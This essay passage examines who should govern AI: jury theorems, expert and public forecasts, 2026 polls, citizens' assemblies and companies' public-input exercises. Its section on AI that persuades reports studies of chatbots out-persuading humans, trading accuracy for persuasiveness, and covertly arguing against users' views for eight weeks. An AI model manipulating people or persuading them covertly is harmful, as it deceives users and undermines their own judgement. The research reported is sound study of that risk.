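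Brennan's own example, the jury, supports the public more than he suggests. Jurors are ordinary people chosen at random who usually start out knowing nothing about the case. Courts make them competent enough by removing those who are obviously biased and having the rest listen to evidence from both sides. A citizens' assembly works in much the same way, and its small size gives members a reason to pay attention. If the other 100 members of a 101-person assembly each voted by tossing a coin, the remaining member would have about an 8% chance of casting the deciding vote, far better than 1 in 60 million. But according to Georgetown University's summary of his 2016 book, *Against Democracy*, Brennan believes that deliberation tends to make people more biased and irrational, a claim that deliberation experiments can test.

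### What a majority can know

Even if each person is a poor judge, a large group of them may be a good one. The Marquis de Condorcet proved a result of this kind in 1785. Suppose a group must choose between two options, one of which is correct, and each member has the same chance of being right. Suppose also that this chance is above 50% and doesn't depend on whether other members are right. Then the probability that the majority is right rises as the group grows (keeping its size odd to avoid ties) and approaches 100%.

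With 101 people, the majority is right whenever at least 51 of them are. The probability of this is the sum of C(101, *k*) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)¹⁰¹⁻ᵏ for every *k* from 51 to 101, where *p* is the probability that each person is right and C(101, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* people out of 101. If each person is right 55% of the time, the majority is right about 84% of the time. A majority of 1,001 such people would be right more than 99.9% of the time. But if each person is right slightly less than half the time, say 45%, a majority of 101 is right only about 16% of the time, and adding more people lowers that further.

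101 mediocre judges can beat one expert who is right 80% of the time, but not three such experts voting independently, whose majority vote would be right about 90% of the time. The theorem is therefore an argument against small panels of experts only if the crowd is very large or the experts tend to make the same mistakes.

Ordinary people often make the same mistakes as each other. A secret ballot stops voters from copying each other, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains, their errors are still not independent, because they have seen the same evidence and share many assumptions. Suppose the evidence is sound on three-quarters of questions, where each person is right 60% of the time, and misleading on the rest, where each is right 40% of the time. Each person is then right 55% of the time overall. A majority vote of 101 people would be right about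 98% of the time when the evidence is sound and 2% when it is misleading, or 74% overall. Adding millions of voters would raise this to at most 75%.

Dietrich and Spiekermann proved in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises* (2012) that, in general, large crowds are fallible but better than small groups. This is more believable than Condorcet's conclusion, and it makes the quality of the evidence more important than the number of voters. Companies produce much of the evidence about their own models, so the public could easily be misled all at once. People who ask a chatbot about AI may also get much the same answer as their neighbours, so a hundred million people who consulted the same three chatbots might contribute few independent judgements. Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (2026), cites an investigation by The Economist which found that 25 frontier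 models tend to compress the world's moral diversity.

### Whether diversity beats ability

Hélène Landemore, the political theorist who wants a citizens' assembly to set the pace of AI, argues in *Why the Many Are Smarter than the Few and Why It Matters* (2012) that a group's success in solving problems depends less on how clever its members are than on their cognitive diversity, meaning how differently they think. In the film *Twelve Angry Men*, for example, a jury is about to convict a defendant until one member dissents, and the others then notice flaws in the evidence that none would have found alone. The simplest way to get more cognitive diversity, she says, is to include more people, even if they are somewhat less able on average. She would choose representatives by lottery for the same reason.

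She relies on a theorem that Lu Hong and Scott Page published in 2004. An example adapted from Romaniega's *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) shows how it works. A problem has four possible solutions, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, worth ¼, ½, ¾ and 1. Ann can improve *a* to *b* and *c* to *d*, but she gets stuck at *b*. Bob can only improve *b* to *c*. Averaged over the four starting points, Ann ends with a solution worth 0.75 and Bob with one worth 0.69, so Ann is the better problem-solver. But two Anns starting from *a* stop at *b*, whereas Ann and Bob together always reach *d*.

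Hong and Page assume that everyone agrees which solutions are better and that nobody ever makes a solution worse. They also assume that no individual can always find the best solution, that somebody in the group can improve any solution that falls short of it, and that one person is the best on average. They conclude that a large enough group picked at random will beat an equally large group of the best individuals. The result became influential well outside mathematics and, according to *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise*, was presented to NASA and cited in a brief to the US Supreme Court.

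The mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), objected that the theorem was false as published, because it also needs the assumption that no two solutions are equally good. She thought the corrected version was trivial. If you choose a group from six problem-solvers by rolling a die fifty times, with repeats allowed, the group will almost certainly contain all six. If you instead roll the die 10,000 times and keep the fifty best results, you get fifty copies of the top performer, and the theorem assumes that fifty copies do no better than one. The "diverse" group therefore wins because it contains everybody, including the top performer, while the "able" group is really one person. Real people do not behave like this. In Thompson's example, ten painters would divide up a house rather than paint the same wall ten times, as ten copies of one algorithm would.

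Hong and Page also ran a computer simulation in which ten problem-solvers picked at random from 6,840 beat the ten best. Thompson got the same result, but when she chose groups to be as diverse as possible, they did worse than a typical random group, so diversity probably doesn't explain the random groups' success. The simulation also assigned values to the solutions at random, so problem-solvers could learn nothing about one solution from another. In computer security or medicine, solving one problem usually helps people solve similar ones.

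Romaniega extended Thompson's criticism to Landemore and proved a rival theorem in which ability beats diversity, under assumptions he considers at least as plausible. He uses it to show that such results depend on their assumptions, and doesn't claim that it applies to real societies. Barrett (2025) argues in *What Can We Learn from the Diversity Trumps Ability Theorem?* that critics have been too quick to dismiss the original theorem's relevance to democracy. But Thompson's objections seem strong enough that nobody should cite it as proof that more people make better decisions. Landemore's argument is still a sensible hypothesis, because a hospital receptionist, for example, may know things about how a cyberattack unfolds that an AI engineer would never think of. However, experts from different fields can provide some of that diversity too, and Landemore accepts that if most people share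 the same prejudice, a majority vote will amplify it.

More basically, neither theorem settles who should decide about AI, because Condorcet assumed that one option is correct, and Hong and Page assumed that everybody ranks the solutions the same way. Their results can therefore support including the public only on questions of fact, where experts have the greatest advantage. When people disagree about what to aim for, the case for including them depends on Dahl's argument, not on mathematics. Landemore makes a similar distinction, noting that the Athenians let only engineers and carpenters advise on building a warship but invited everyone to speak about the city's general direction.

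### Releasing a model that finds security flaws

DemocracyNext's *Public deliberation can’t be an afterthought in AI governance* argues that experts can say what is possible, but public deliberation is needed to say what is desirable. Actual decisions are harder to divide up this way. One example is deciding whether to release a model that is very good at finding flaws in software. Defenders could use it to repair their systems, and criminals could use it to break into them. Anthropic faced a decision like this in 2026, when it voluntarily withheld its Mythos model.

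| Part of the decision | Kind | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Can the model find unknown flaws and write working attacks? | Technical | Testers can measure it |
| Can users get round its safeguards? | Technical | Testers can try, though they may miss a method |
| Will defenders repair flaws faster than criminals exploit them? | Technical | It has a factual answer, but one that nobody knows in advance |
| Is closing a hospital for a week worse than stealing $1 billion from banks? | Value judgement | It compares different kinds of harm |
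| May some people be put in danger to protect others? | Value judgement | It concerns fairness |
| Who should get the model early? | Mixed | It depends on who can repair systems and whose systems matter most |
| Is the evidence good enough to go ahead? | Mixed | It depends on how likely a mistake is and how bad it would be |

Experts should have the most influence over the technical questions, but they can be very unsure about them. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked AI experts how much money Americans would report losing to cybercrime. Reported losses were nearly $21 billion in 2025, and the experts' median forecast for 2031 was $46 billion if AI progressed slowly and $70 billion if it progressed rapidly. Experts who predicted high losses argued that AI favours attackers, because many defenders depend on old systems and on people who are easily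 fooled.

Suppose the experts did agree. They estimate that releasing the model now would save large companies $10 billion but cost hospitals, small towns and pensioners $6 billion because they can't protect themselves in time. The total gain is $4 billion, but the people who lose are not the people who benefit, and knowledge of software can't show whether that is acceptable. Now suppose the experts find that giving defenders the model three months before everyone else would reduce the benefit to $9 billion and the losses to $1 billion. The total gain doubles, and most of the moral disagreement disappears because the losses are so much smaller. Experts may therefore be most useful to the public when they invent better options, since a public vote on only "release" or "don't release" would leave out the early release to defenders.

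The last row of the table is the hardest to assign. The philosopher Richard Rudner pointed out in 1953 that scientists need stronger evidence that a drug is not poisonous than that a batch of belt buckles is not defective, because a mistake about the drug would be worse. An AI evaluator who reports that a model poses "no significant risk" has likewise decided how much risk is significant. She can avoid making that decision for everyone by reporting that she expects, say, a 2% to 8% chance of a major attack. But somebody must still choose which tests to run and when to stop, and the public can't vote on every one of those choices. The split between facts and values is a good guide to who should make the final decision on a question, but the public and the experts still have to work together.

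### How far the experts disagree

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI scientists, people in the industry, economists and policy researchers. It puts the same questions to members of the public and to superforecasters, who are people with an excellent record of predicting events. In the spring of 2026 it asked when most of its panellists would agree that artificial general intelligence exists, defined roughly as AI that does nearly all non-physical work better than 90% of professionals, at no more than five times the cost. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance of this happening before 2100. If it does, the median forecast is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. This range reflects a typical expert's own uncertainty, separate from any disagreement among experts.

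Experts also differ over whether AI will be good for the country. About 57.5% of them expected it to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42% of the public. The gap was wider on whether AI would improve people's ability to make difficult decisions, which 58.3% of experts and 36.9% of the public expected. But about two-thirds of each group expected people to get worse at forming meaningful relationships.

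In at least one survey, the public was less worried about AI than experts were. The Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely AI was to cause an event by 2050 that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion in damage. The median answer was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. If each group had voted on whether such an event was more likely than not, the experts would have said yes and the public no. Unless the experts are wrong, this result counts against the hope that Condorcet's theorem will make the public right about AI risk. It also counts against the fear that ignorant voters would panic and ban everything, since the people who know more were more worried on this question.

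Forecasts of much larger disasters depended heavily on how fast AI improves. The median expert gave a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity by 2100 if progress up to 2030 is slow, and a 10% chance if it is rapid. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves less time to adapt. They disagreed partly about politics, because some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before anything so deadly happened. Computer scientists have no obvious advantage in predicting how Congress would respond to those smaller disasters.

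Nobody can yet check forecasts for 2100, but some of the short-term ones already look too low. In a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the institute asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measuring tasks by how long they take a human expert. The median expert said 3.4 hours, and the median member of the public said 3. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the evaluation organisation METR reported that a preview of Mythos had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes, which exceeded the public's forecast for December and was close to the experts'.

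### Which experts to trust

A layperson can reasonably defer to experts about facts when they agree, but when they disagree she has to judge for herself whom to believe. The philosopher Alvin Goldman suggested in 2001 that she could consider how well each expert answers the other's arguments, how many other experts agree, what their credentials are, whether they have a stake in the answer and how often they have been right before. She can do all of this without understanding how an AI model works. Agreement is weaker evidence if the experts all learned from the same people, because they may share the same errors, which would also make Condorcet's majority less reliable.

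Ordinary people do not always need to decide which expert is right. If one expert puts the chance of catastrophe at 2% and another at 10%, someone who would refuse even a 1% chance can ignore the disagreement. It matters to someone who would accept up to 5%, because only the first estimate is below that limit. How much the experts' disagreement matters therefore depends on how much risk people are willing to take, which experts cannot decide for them.

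Many of the people who know the most about frontier AI work for the companies that build it. Their salaries, and often their shares, depend on the work continuing, and they have spent years among colleagues who believe it is worthwhile. They may still be right, and their views deserve more weight when they speak against their own interests, as when an engineer resigns to warn about her employer's models. Warnings from the company itself are harder to interpret, because calling a product dangerously powerful can also be a way of advertising it.

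A drug company's scientists usually know more about a new drug than anyone else, but Americans do not let them approve it. The company must submit its trial data to the Food and Drug Administration, whose staff can check the analysis and ask for more data. Outsiders can challenge AI developers in this way only if they can see the evidence, and the companies still keep much of it private.

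## What the public thinks, before and after deliberation

Most Americans think AI is moving too fast and want more regulation of it, but few have had a reason to study either question. Polls record their raw opinion, the answer a person gives on the spot with whatever she knows. A considered judgement is the view she would hold after learning about the issue and hearing from people who disagree with her. The two may be the same, since someone who knows little about AI can have good reasons to distrust the people building it. But a poll can't show whether her answer would change after a weekend of study.

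### What the polls of 2026 found

*Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) collects five national polls about the pace of AI, with margins of error from 2.5 to 3.5 percentage points.

| Pollster and dates | Sample | Question | Too fast, slow down or stop | Too slow or speed up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Economist/YouGov, 2–5 October | 1,381 registered voters | Is AI "advancing too quickly or too slowly"? | 71% | 1% |
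| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | 2,140 adults | Is AI technology in the US developing too fast, not fast enough or about right? | 64% | 8% |
| Quinnipiac, 24–27 September | 1,202 adults | Should companies stop or slow the development of powerful systems "until their safety can be evaluated", keep the current pace or move faster? | 77% | 5% |
| CBS News/YouGov, 16–18 September | 2,051 adults | What should companies do about "the speed of A.I. research and development"? | 55% | 7% |
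| Fox News, 23–26 January | 1,005 registered voters | Is "the use of artificial intelligence" moving too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 59% | 6% |

The most consistent result is that few people want AI to go faster. Support for slowing down varies much more. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a September poll of 1,502 registered voters in which half said that AI was moving too fast.

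Support for regulation is broad and seems to be growing. In October the University of Southern California polled 2,980 Americans, and 76% said the government was doing too little to regulate AI, as did 73% of those who use AI every day (Agsten and Bruine de Bruin, 2026, *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI*). The Annenberg Public Policy Center had found 65% in February and March, though part of the increase may come from differences in the two pollsters' methods. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is better evidence of a trend because it compares the organisation's own polls, in which the share wanting more regulation rose from 60% in December 2025 to 66% in October 2026.

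Many Republicans in particular apparently want AI to be regulated but not slowed down. In the Southern California survey, 68% of Republicans said the government was doing too little to regulate AI, but only 41% of Republicans told CBS that companies should slow down or stop.

The largest majorities favour outside checks on the companies. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 86% of adults supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% opposed it. Polling ended two days before the companies signed the White House Accord, which left those standards voluntary. Austin cites a Wall Street Journal poll in which 57% wanted immediate federal regulation and 63% wanted a pause in AI development and data centre construction until safeguards were in place. The 63% figure is hard to interpret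 because some people who supported the pause may not care how fast AI improves, but want to keep a data centre from raising their electricity bills.

### How much depends on the question

CBS and Quinnipiac polled about a week apart, and their results differ by 22 points. With samples of this size, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about 4 points. Quinnipiac told people that stopping or slowing down would let someone evaluate the systems' safety, which implied that nobody had done this yet. CBS gave no reason. Quinnipiac found 30% in favour of stopping, and CBS found 12%. The pollsters also reached people in different ways, so wording may not explain the whole gap, but it probably explains most of it.

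Campaigners often write poll questions that are hard to say no to. Demand Progress (2025) asked 2,000 adults whether companies should have to "prove their systems are safe before releasing them to the public", and 76% said yes. The question left out what such proof would cost and whether anyone knows how to provide it. Pollsters who aren't campaigning can also write slanted questions. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* describes a 2025 survey of 1,509 adults in which 67% favoured a pause, but the question began "Some experts have proposed" and didn't mention the experts who disagree.

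In September 2026, 68% of voters backed a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to pause AI and ban superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026). That result can be consistent with the 12% who told CBS that companies should stop, because a pause is temporary and Verasight's version applied only to systems that can outperform humans at most tasks. A person could support that pause and want ordinary AI development merely to slow down. Neither poll shows how long voters think the pause should last or what should end it.

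The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, tried to find out whether support for oversight depends on how the question is worded. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports its poll of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June, who had to choose between mandatory safety standards and various alternatives, including no regulation and a ban. They preferred mandatory standards to every alternative. The institute has an interest in this result, but a forced choice is a fairer test than a yes-or-no question, and the result fits the independent polls. Wording therefore seems to change how many people want a slowdown much more than how many want oversight.

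### Costs the polls leave out

Quinnipiac's question about safety standards at least mentioned a drawback, that AI development might slow down, but it didn't say by how much or what Americans would lose. A respondent may have imagined waiting a few extra months for a better chatbot, and might answer differently if slower development meant that a cancer treatment arrived five years late or a Chinese company took the lead.

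In the same poll, 69% of respondents considered it important to stay ahead of China. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) notes that it is unclear how they would rank this against safety. Gallup found that Americans want the United States to advance in AI and to keep rules for safety and data security. People can reasonably want both, but a government may have to give up some of one to get more of the other.

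A Fox News poll came closer to asking about the conflict. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reported that in December 2025 eight in ten voters preferred careful development to manage the risks, while two in ten preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. This is decent evidence that rivalry with China does not make most people want to race. However, "careful" is an attractive word, and the question left out how much of its lead the US would lose.

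When pollsters do spell out the terms, some people change their minds. Chalfant (2026), in *Americans open to data centers with guardrails, poll finds*, reports that support for statewide bans on new data centres softened if companies promised to pay the related electricity costs and reduce the damage to the local environment. Those who changed their answers objected more to these costs and damage than to the data centres themselves. Some opposition to fast AI development might likewise shrink if people expected a share of the benefits.

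### How much people care

Voters can have an opinion about AI without caring much about the issue. In the poll that Gold reported, AI came last of 13 issues. In October 2026, Navigator Research asked people to choose the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on, and 21% included AI, up from 7% in December 2025. AI ranked close to crime and taxes but far below inflation and the cost of living, which 61% chose.

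This weakens the polls in two ways. First, politicians can ignore a large majority if few of its members will vote on the issue. *'Give the American people a say in how AI develops'* (Gioino, 2026) compares AI with gun control, where background checks have close to 90% support and Congress still rarely acts. Second, people who have barely thought about a subject often give an opinion out of politeness. In a well-known experiment in the late 1970s, George Bishop and colleagues asked people in Cincinnati about repealing the Public Affairs Act of 1975. About a third gave an opinion, although the act did not exist. People encounter AI every day, so their views on it are surely firmer than that, but this isn't obviously true of their views on a federal licensing scheme.

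### Whom people trust to decide

Gold says Democrats and Republicans in her poll agreed that the American public, not billionaires in Silicon Valley, should decide the future of AI. This is the most direct support for a public say in any of these polls. But the poll's sponsor, Alex Bores, had an interest in the result. He commissioned it for his new nonprofit, Who Decides, and his message is that Americans should have a say in how AI develops. He is a New York state legislator who lost a congressional primary in which a group funded partly by OpenAI's president spent over $7.6 million against him. A choice between the public and billionaires also omits Congress, regulators and scientists, whom many people might prefer to both.

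Pollsters who offered more choices got a different answer. Navigator Research let people pick the three bodies they most trusted to regulate AI. Independent experts outside government and industry came first with 48%, ahead of a new federal agency like the Food and Drug Administration with 33%. AI companies and an international organisation each got 21%, and 17% trusted nobody on the list. When the Future of Life Institute (2025) asked who should determine the development of advanced AI, international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations all ranked ahead of the companies. So the public seems to prefer delegation in Dahl's sense, with experts doing the work, over settling the questions itself. But Navigator Research reports no option for a body of ordinary citizens, and most Americans have probably never heard of a citizens' assembly.

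Polls show low public trust in those who currently hold the power. Quinnipiac found that 74% of adults have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), 43% thought rules drafted by the industry were designed mainly to benefit the companies, and 9% thought they were meant mainly to protect the public. Government is not much more popular. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 31% approve of how Trump is dealing with AI and 39% trust neither party to handle it well. A Fox News poll in early 2026 found that 63% lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly.

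People therefore want the government to regulate AI and doubt that it can. These views are compatible, since someone can want better regulation because she has seen the government regulate badly. But the combination makes polls a poor guide to which institution should have the power. Annenberg found 52% in favour of the federal government taking the lead over the states, while the advocacy group Public Citizen (2026) reports that voters trust the states over the federal government by more than three to one. Public Citizen opposes federal preemption of state AI laws, and Annenberg has no stake in it. The questions also differ, and a person may think Washington should lead but still trust her own state more.

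### How a citizens' assembly works

Suppose Congress asked a citizens' assembly of 100 people whether defenders should get early access to a model that finds security flaws.

Organisers would start with a lottery, usually by writing to thousands of randomly chosen addresses. Most people ignore such letters. Climate Assembly UK, which six House of Commons committees set up in 2019, wrote to 30,000 households, and 1,748 people volunteered. Organisers would then run a second lottery among the volunteers, balanced so that the members match the population on traits such as age, sex, region and education. Many assemblies also pay members and cover their travel and childcare, since otherwise people with money and free time would dominate.

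Balancing by age and sex does not remove every bias. Suppose half the population is worried about AI, and 6% of the worried people accept the invitation but only 3% of the others do. Two-thirds of the volunteers will then be worried, and so will about two-thirds of an assembly chosen from them at random. The organisers can correct this by asking volunteers about their views and balancing for those as well, as Climate Assembly UK did for concern about climate change.

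Members then receive a briefing, ideally one that people on opposing sides have checked. In the example, a security company, a hospital, a civil liberties group and the model's developer might all have to approve it. Members hear from experts and question them, often after agreeing on the questions in small groups. They spend much of the remaining time in groups of perhaps eight, where a facilitator keeps talkative members from taking over and encourages quieter ones to speak. Finally, they draft recommendations, amend them and vote, usually by secret ballot.

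In the last step, the assembly hands its recommendations to someone who can act on them. An assembly can complete the earlier steps perfectly and still achieve nothing if Congress never replies. Some governments promise in advance to answer each recommendation in writing, and a few have promised a referendum.

A deliberative poll, a method developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, uses most of the same steps as an assembly, but its purpose is to measure how deliberation changes people's opinions. Usually several hundred people answer a questionnaire privately before and after they deliberate, and they don't have to agree on anything. Organisers often give the same questionnaire to a control group that doesn't deliberate, to separate the effects of deliberation from those of the week's news. The larger sample also reduces the margin of error, which is about 4 points with 500 randomly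 chosen people and about 10 with 100. A 55–45 vote in an assembly of 100 is therefore weak evidence of which side the whole country would take after deliberating, while an 80–20 vote is strong evidence.

The Program for Public Consultation (2025) uses a method that falls between an ordinary poll and group deliberation, and costs less than deliberation. Its questionnaire on AI explains the issues to respondents before asking for their views. This fills some gaps in their knowledge, but they read alone and never have to defend their opinions to anyone.

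### Whether deliberation improves judgement

Some evidence supports Brennan's claim that deliberation makes people more biased. In 2005 David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie brought together small groups in Colorado, liberals in Boulder and conservatives in Colorado Springs, to discuss climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions. After talking to people who mostly agreed with them, the liberals became more liberal and the conservatives more conservative.

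Assemblies and deliberative polls avoid this by mixing people. In 2019 Fishkin and his colleagues gathered more than 500 registered voters from across the United States for a long weekend called America in One Room. Beforehand, about 79% of Republican participants wanted to make undocumented immigrants return to their home countries before applying to live in the United States legally. Afterwards about 40% did. Democrats also moved away from some of their party's more expensive proposals. The two sides moved closer together and disliked each other less, and the control group did not change in the same way.

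This is good evidence against the claim that deliberation always makes people more partisan, though it doesn't show that the new opinions were better, because no one can score an immigration policy as correct. It also shows that opinions can move by 40 points in a few days, even on a subject Americans had been arguing about for years. Views on how fast AI should develop are probably less settled than views on immigration, so Quinnipiac's 77% may not reflect what the public would want after thinking it over.

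### What happened when AI companies asked

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to help draft a constitution for a chatbot. Participants used an online tool called Polis to submit 1,127 short statements, such as rules the AI should follow, and cast 38,252 votes on them. Polis grouped people who voted alike and searched for statements that every group supported.

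One way to score a statement is to multiply together the share of each group that agrees with it. If 95% of one group and 50% of another agree, the statement scores 0.95 × 0.50, or about 0.48. A statement that 70% of each group agrees with scores 0.49 and ranks higher, even though its overall support is lower if the groups are the same size (70% against 72.5%). This method favours common ground over the wishes of the larger or more united group. It also excludes some of the questions that matter most. Participants disagreed about whether an AI should put the common good above individual liberty, so neither position made it into the constitution.

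The public's constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own by about half. Anthropic trained a small model on each. Huang, Siddarth, Lovitt and colleagues (2024) report in *Collective Constitutional AI* that the two models were about equally capable, but the one trained on the public's version showed less social bias. Anthropic kept its own constitution and later added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights. The exercise involved very little deliberation. Participants voted on each other's statements but did not discuss them or hear from experts, and nobody measured whether they changed their minds.

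In 2023 OpenAI paid ten teams $100,000 each to try out democratic ways of setting rules for AI, but said at the start that the experiments would not bind it. One team, now the Meaning Alignment Institute, asked 500 Americans what a chatbot should consider when, for example, a girl asks it whether to have an abortion. Participants explained the values behind their answers and judged whether one value was wiser than another in that situation. About 89% thought the result was fair, even if their own value wasn't judged the wisest. Other teams found that public opinion could change from one day to the next, which makes it hard for a company to base rules on it. In 2025 OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people from various countries about how its models should behave. They mostly agreed with its *Model Spec*. OpenAI chose which of the disagreements to act on and changed the document in some of those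 places.

Meta came closest to proper deliberation because it hired Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which Fishkin directs. Their first forum, in 2022, gathered more than 6,000 people from 32 countries to discuss bullying in virtual reality. In 2023, another 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States deliberated about chatbots. Afterwards, majorities accepted chatbots acting like humans and using past conversations to improve their answers, provided that users knew about it, but Meta treated the results as advice.

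The method has since spread to other companies. In 2025 the Stanford lab announced a forum on AI agents with Cohere, Meta, Oracle and PayPal, and DoorDash and Microsoft joined later. The forum compared the opinions of people in the United States and India before and after they deliberated. Joint sponsorship makes it harder for any one company to slant the briefing in its favor, but all six sell or use AI, and none has to act on the participants' opinions.

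### Who chooses the question, and who acts on the answer

All of these exercises concerned the direction of AI, and mostly how chatbots and agents should behave. The companies did not ask whether they should train the next model, how much risk was acceptable or who should get the profits. A sponsor can run an honest process and still avoid unwelcome answers by choosing what to ask. In August 2025 Reuters revealed that Meta's internal guidelines had allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. It is hard to believe that any random sample of the public would have approved this rule, but the public did not know about it and so could not reject it.

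Governments also choose the questions that assemblies answer. In 2019 the French government asked a climate convention of 150 citizens how to cut emissions by at least 40% in a socially just way, so its members could not decide that 40% was the wrong target. The remedy is to share control of the agenda by letting a committee that includes the sponsor's critics set the question and giving members a right to add to it. Members of an AI assembly who were asked how a model should behave could then reply that nobody should build it yet.

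The French convention is also the standard warning that a citizens' assembly may have little influence. President Emmanuel Macron promised that its proposals would go "without filter" to parliament, to a referendum or directly into regulation. The convention made 149 proposals. Macron immediately rejected three, and his government and parliament weakened or dropped many others. When the members met again in 2021, they graded the government's response at an average of about 3 out of 10. They had given up their weekends for months, and some felt that the government had used them to make its own policy look popular.

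Ireland did better with its citizens' assembly of 99 people and a chair. In 2017 the assembly considered the country's constitutional ban on abortion, and 64% of those voting recommended allowing abortion without restriction as to reasons. Parliament called a referendum, and 66.4% of voters agreed to remove the ban in May 2018. The two figures are close partly by luck, since the questions differed. But the assembly had a clear route to a decision, and its members did not have to impose their view on anyone, because the whole electorate made the final decision. This largely answers the objection that a hundred people chosen by lottery have no right to bind everyone else.

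Advice can influence a company even when it isn't binding. OpenAI changed its *Model Spec* in response to public input, and publishing the results makes it more embarrassing for a company to do the opposite of what people recommended. But a company can also ignore the advice and still tell regulators that it consulted people. However good the discussion, the company forums give participants little power to decide.

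### AI that persuades

During deliberation, a biased briefing, a charming expert or a forceful member of a small group can change people's opinions without improving them. The problem is more serious for decisions about AI, because many people would ask AI systems to help them understand the issue, and the companies that make those systems have a stake in the outcome.

Hackenburg and colleagues found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026) that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. An assembly can cross-examine a charming expert who is wrong, but would find it harder to cross-examine an AI that talks to each member separately and can produce arguments faster than anyone can check them. In earlier research on nearly 77,000 people in Britain, Hackenburg and a larger team found that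 AI persuaded mainly by supplying many factual claims, and that the techniques that made it more persuasive also tended to make it less accurate.

Hidden persuasion seems much weaker. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, November 2026) reports an experiment with 3,160 people in which a chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, it had moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for a single conversation in which the chatbot openly tried to persuade. This eases the fear that a developer could quietly turn the public in its favour through everyday use, though one point can decide a close election and the experiment covered only one policy. Assemblies may still be vulnerable, because their members meet to hear arguments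 about a single subject, much as people did in the open conversation.

Moving someone's opinion by 21 points is not necessarily manipulation. America in One Room moved some opinions further, and its organisers count that as a success, but its participants heard the other side. A chatbot may serve members as a very patient expert if it gives them the best arguments on both sides. If it gives them only the case for a faster release, organisers have a problem even if every sentence is true.

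The organisers of an assembly can protect it from undue influence fairly easily. They can keep members' names secret until the vote, as courts sometimes do with jurors, provide one chatbot that both sides have tested, and publish the transcripts. They can also run a control group that reads the same briefing without the chatbot, to measure how much the chatbot changed people's views. Nobody can do this for a whole electorate, because each voter may discuss AI policy privately with a chatbot made by one of the companies the policy would regulate.

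## Whether public deliberation is too slow

A citizens' assembly needs time to hear evidence and argue about it, and frontier AI may change too fast to allow that time. The speed objection goes like this:

1. Frontier AI changes substantially within months.
2. Public deliberation takes many months.
3. A country that waits for the result loses its lead to a rival that doesn't wait.
4. Therefore people who can decide quickly should make the decisions.

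Many people who worry about AI accept that there is little time. According to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), more than 200 economists and AI researchers signed a statement in July 2026 calling for urgent preparation for AI's effects on the economy. Anton Korinek, an economist who helped organise the statement and is on leave at Anthropic, said that steam, electricity and computers each gave societies decades to adapt, whereas AI "may give us only a few years". But a few years would be enough for several citizens' assemblies. Deliberation would be too slow only if AI changed so much within a single year that an assembly's conclusions were useless by the time it reached them.

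### How far AI moves while people deliberate

METR tracks AI's progress by time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. The tasks are mostly in software, and their length is measured by how long they take a skilled human. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models have reached up to 27 hours.

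At this rate, the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. A nine-month assembly that began when AI could do 27-hour tasks would report when AI could do tasks of about 153 hours, nearly six times as long and close to a month of full-time work. If the assembly took eighteen months, the horizon would grow by a factor of 32 to 864 hours, or about five months of full-time work.

Real assemblies have taken about this long. The table shows how far time horizons would grow at the current rate during some Irish and French assemblies.

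| Process | Months | Doublings | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| French convention on the end of life, December 2022 to April 2023 | 4 | 1.1 | 2-fold |
| Irish assembly's meetings on abortion, November 2016 to April 2017 | 5 | 1.4 | 2.6-fold |
| French climate convention, October 2019 to June 2020 | 8.5 | 2.4 | 5-fold |
| Irish assembly's first meeting on abortion to the referendum, May 2018 | 18 | 5 | 32-fold |
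| French climate convention's first meeting to the climate law, August 2021 | 22.5 | 6.3 | 76-fold |

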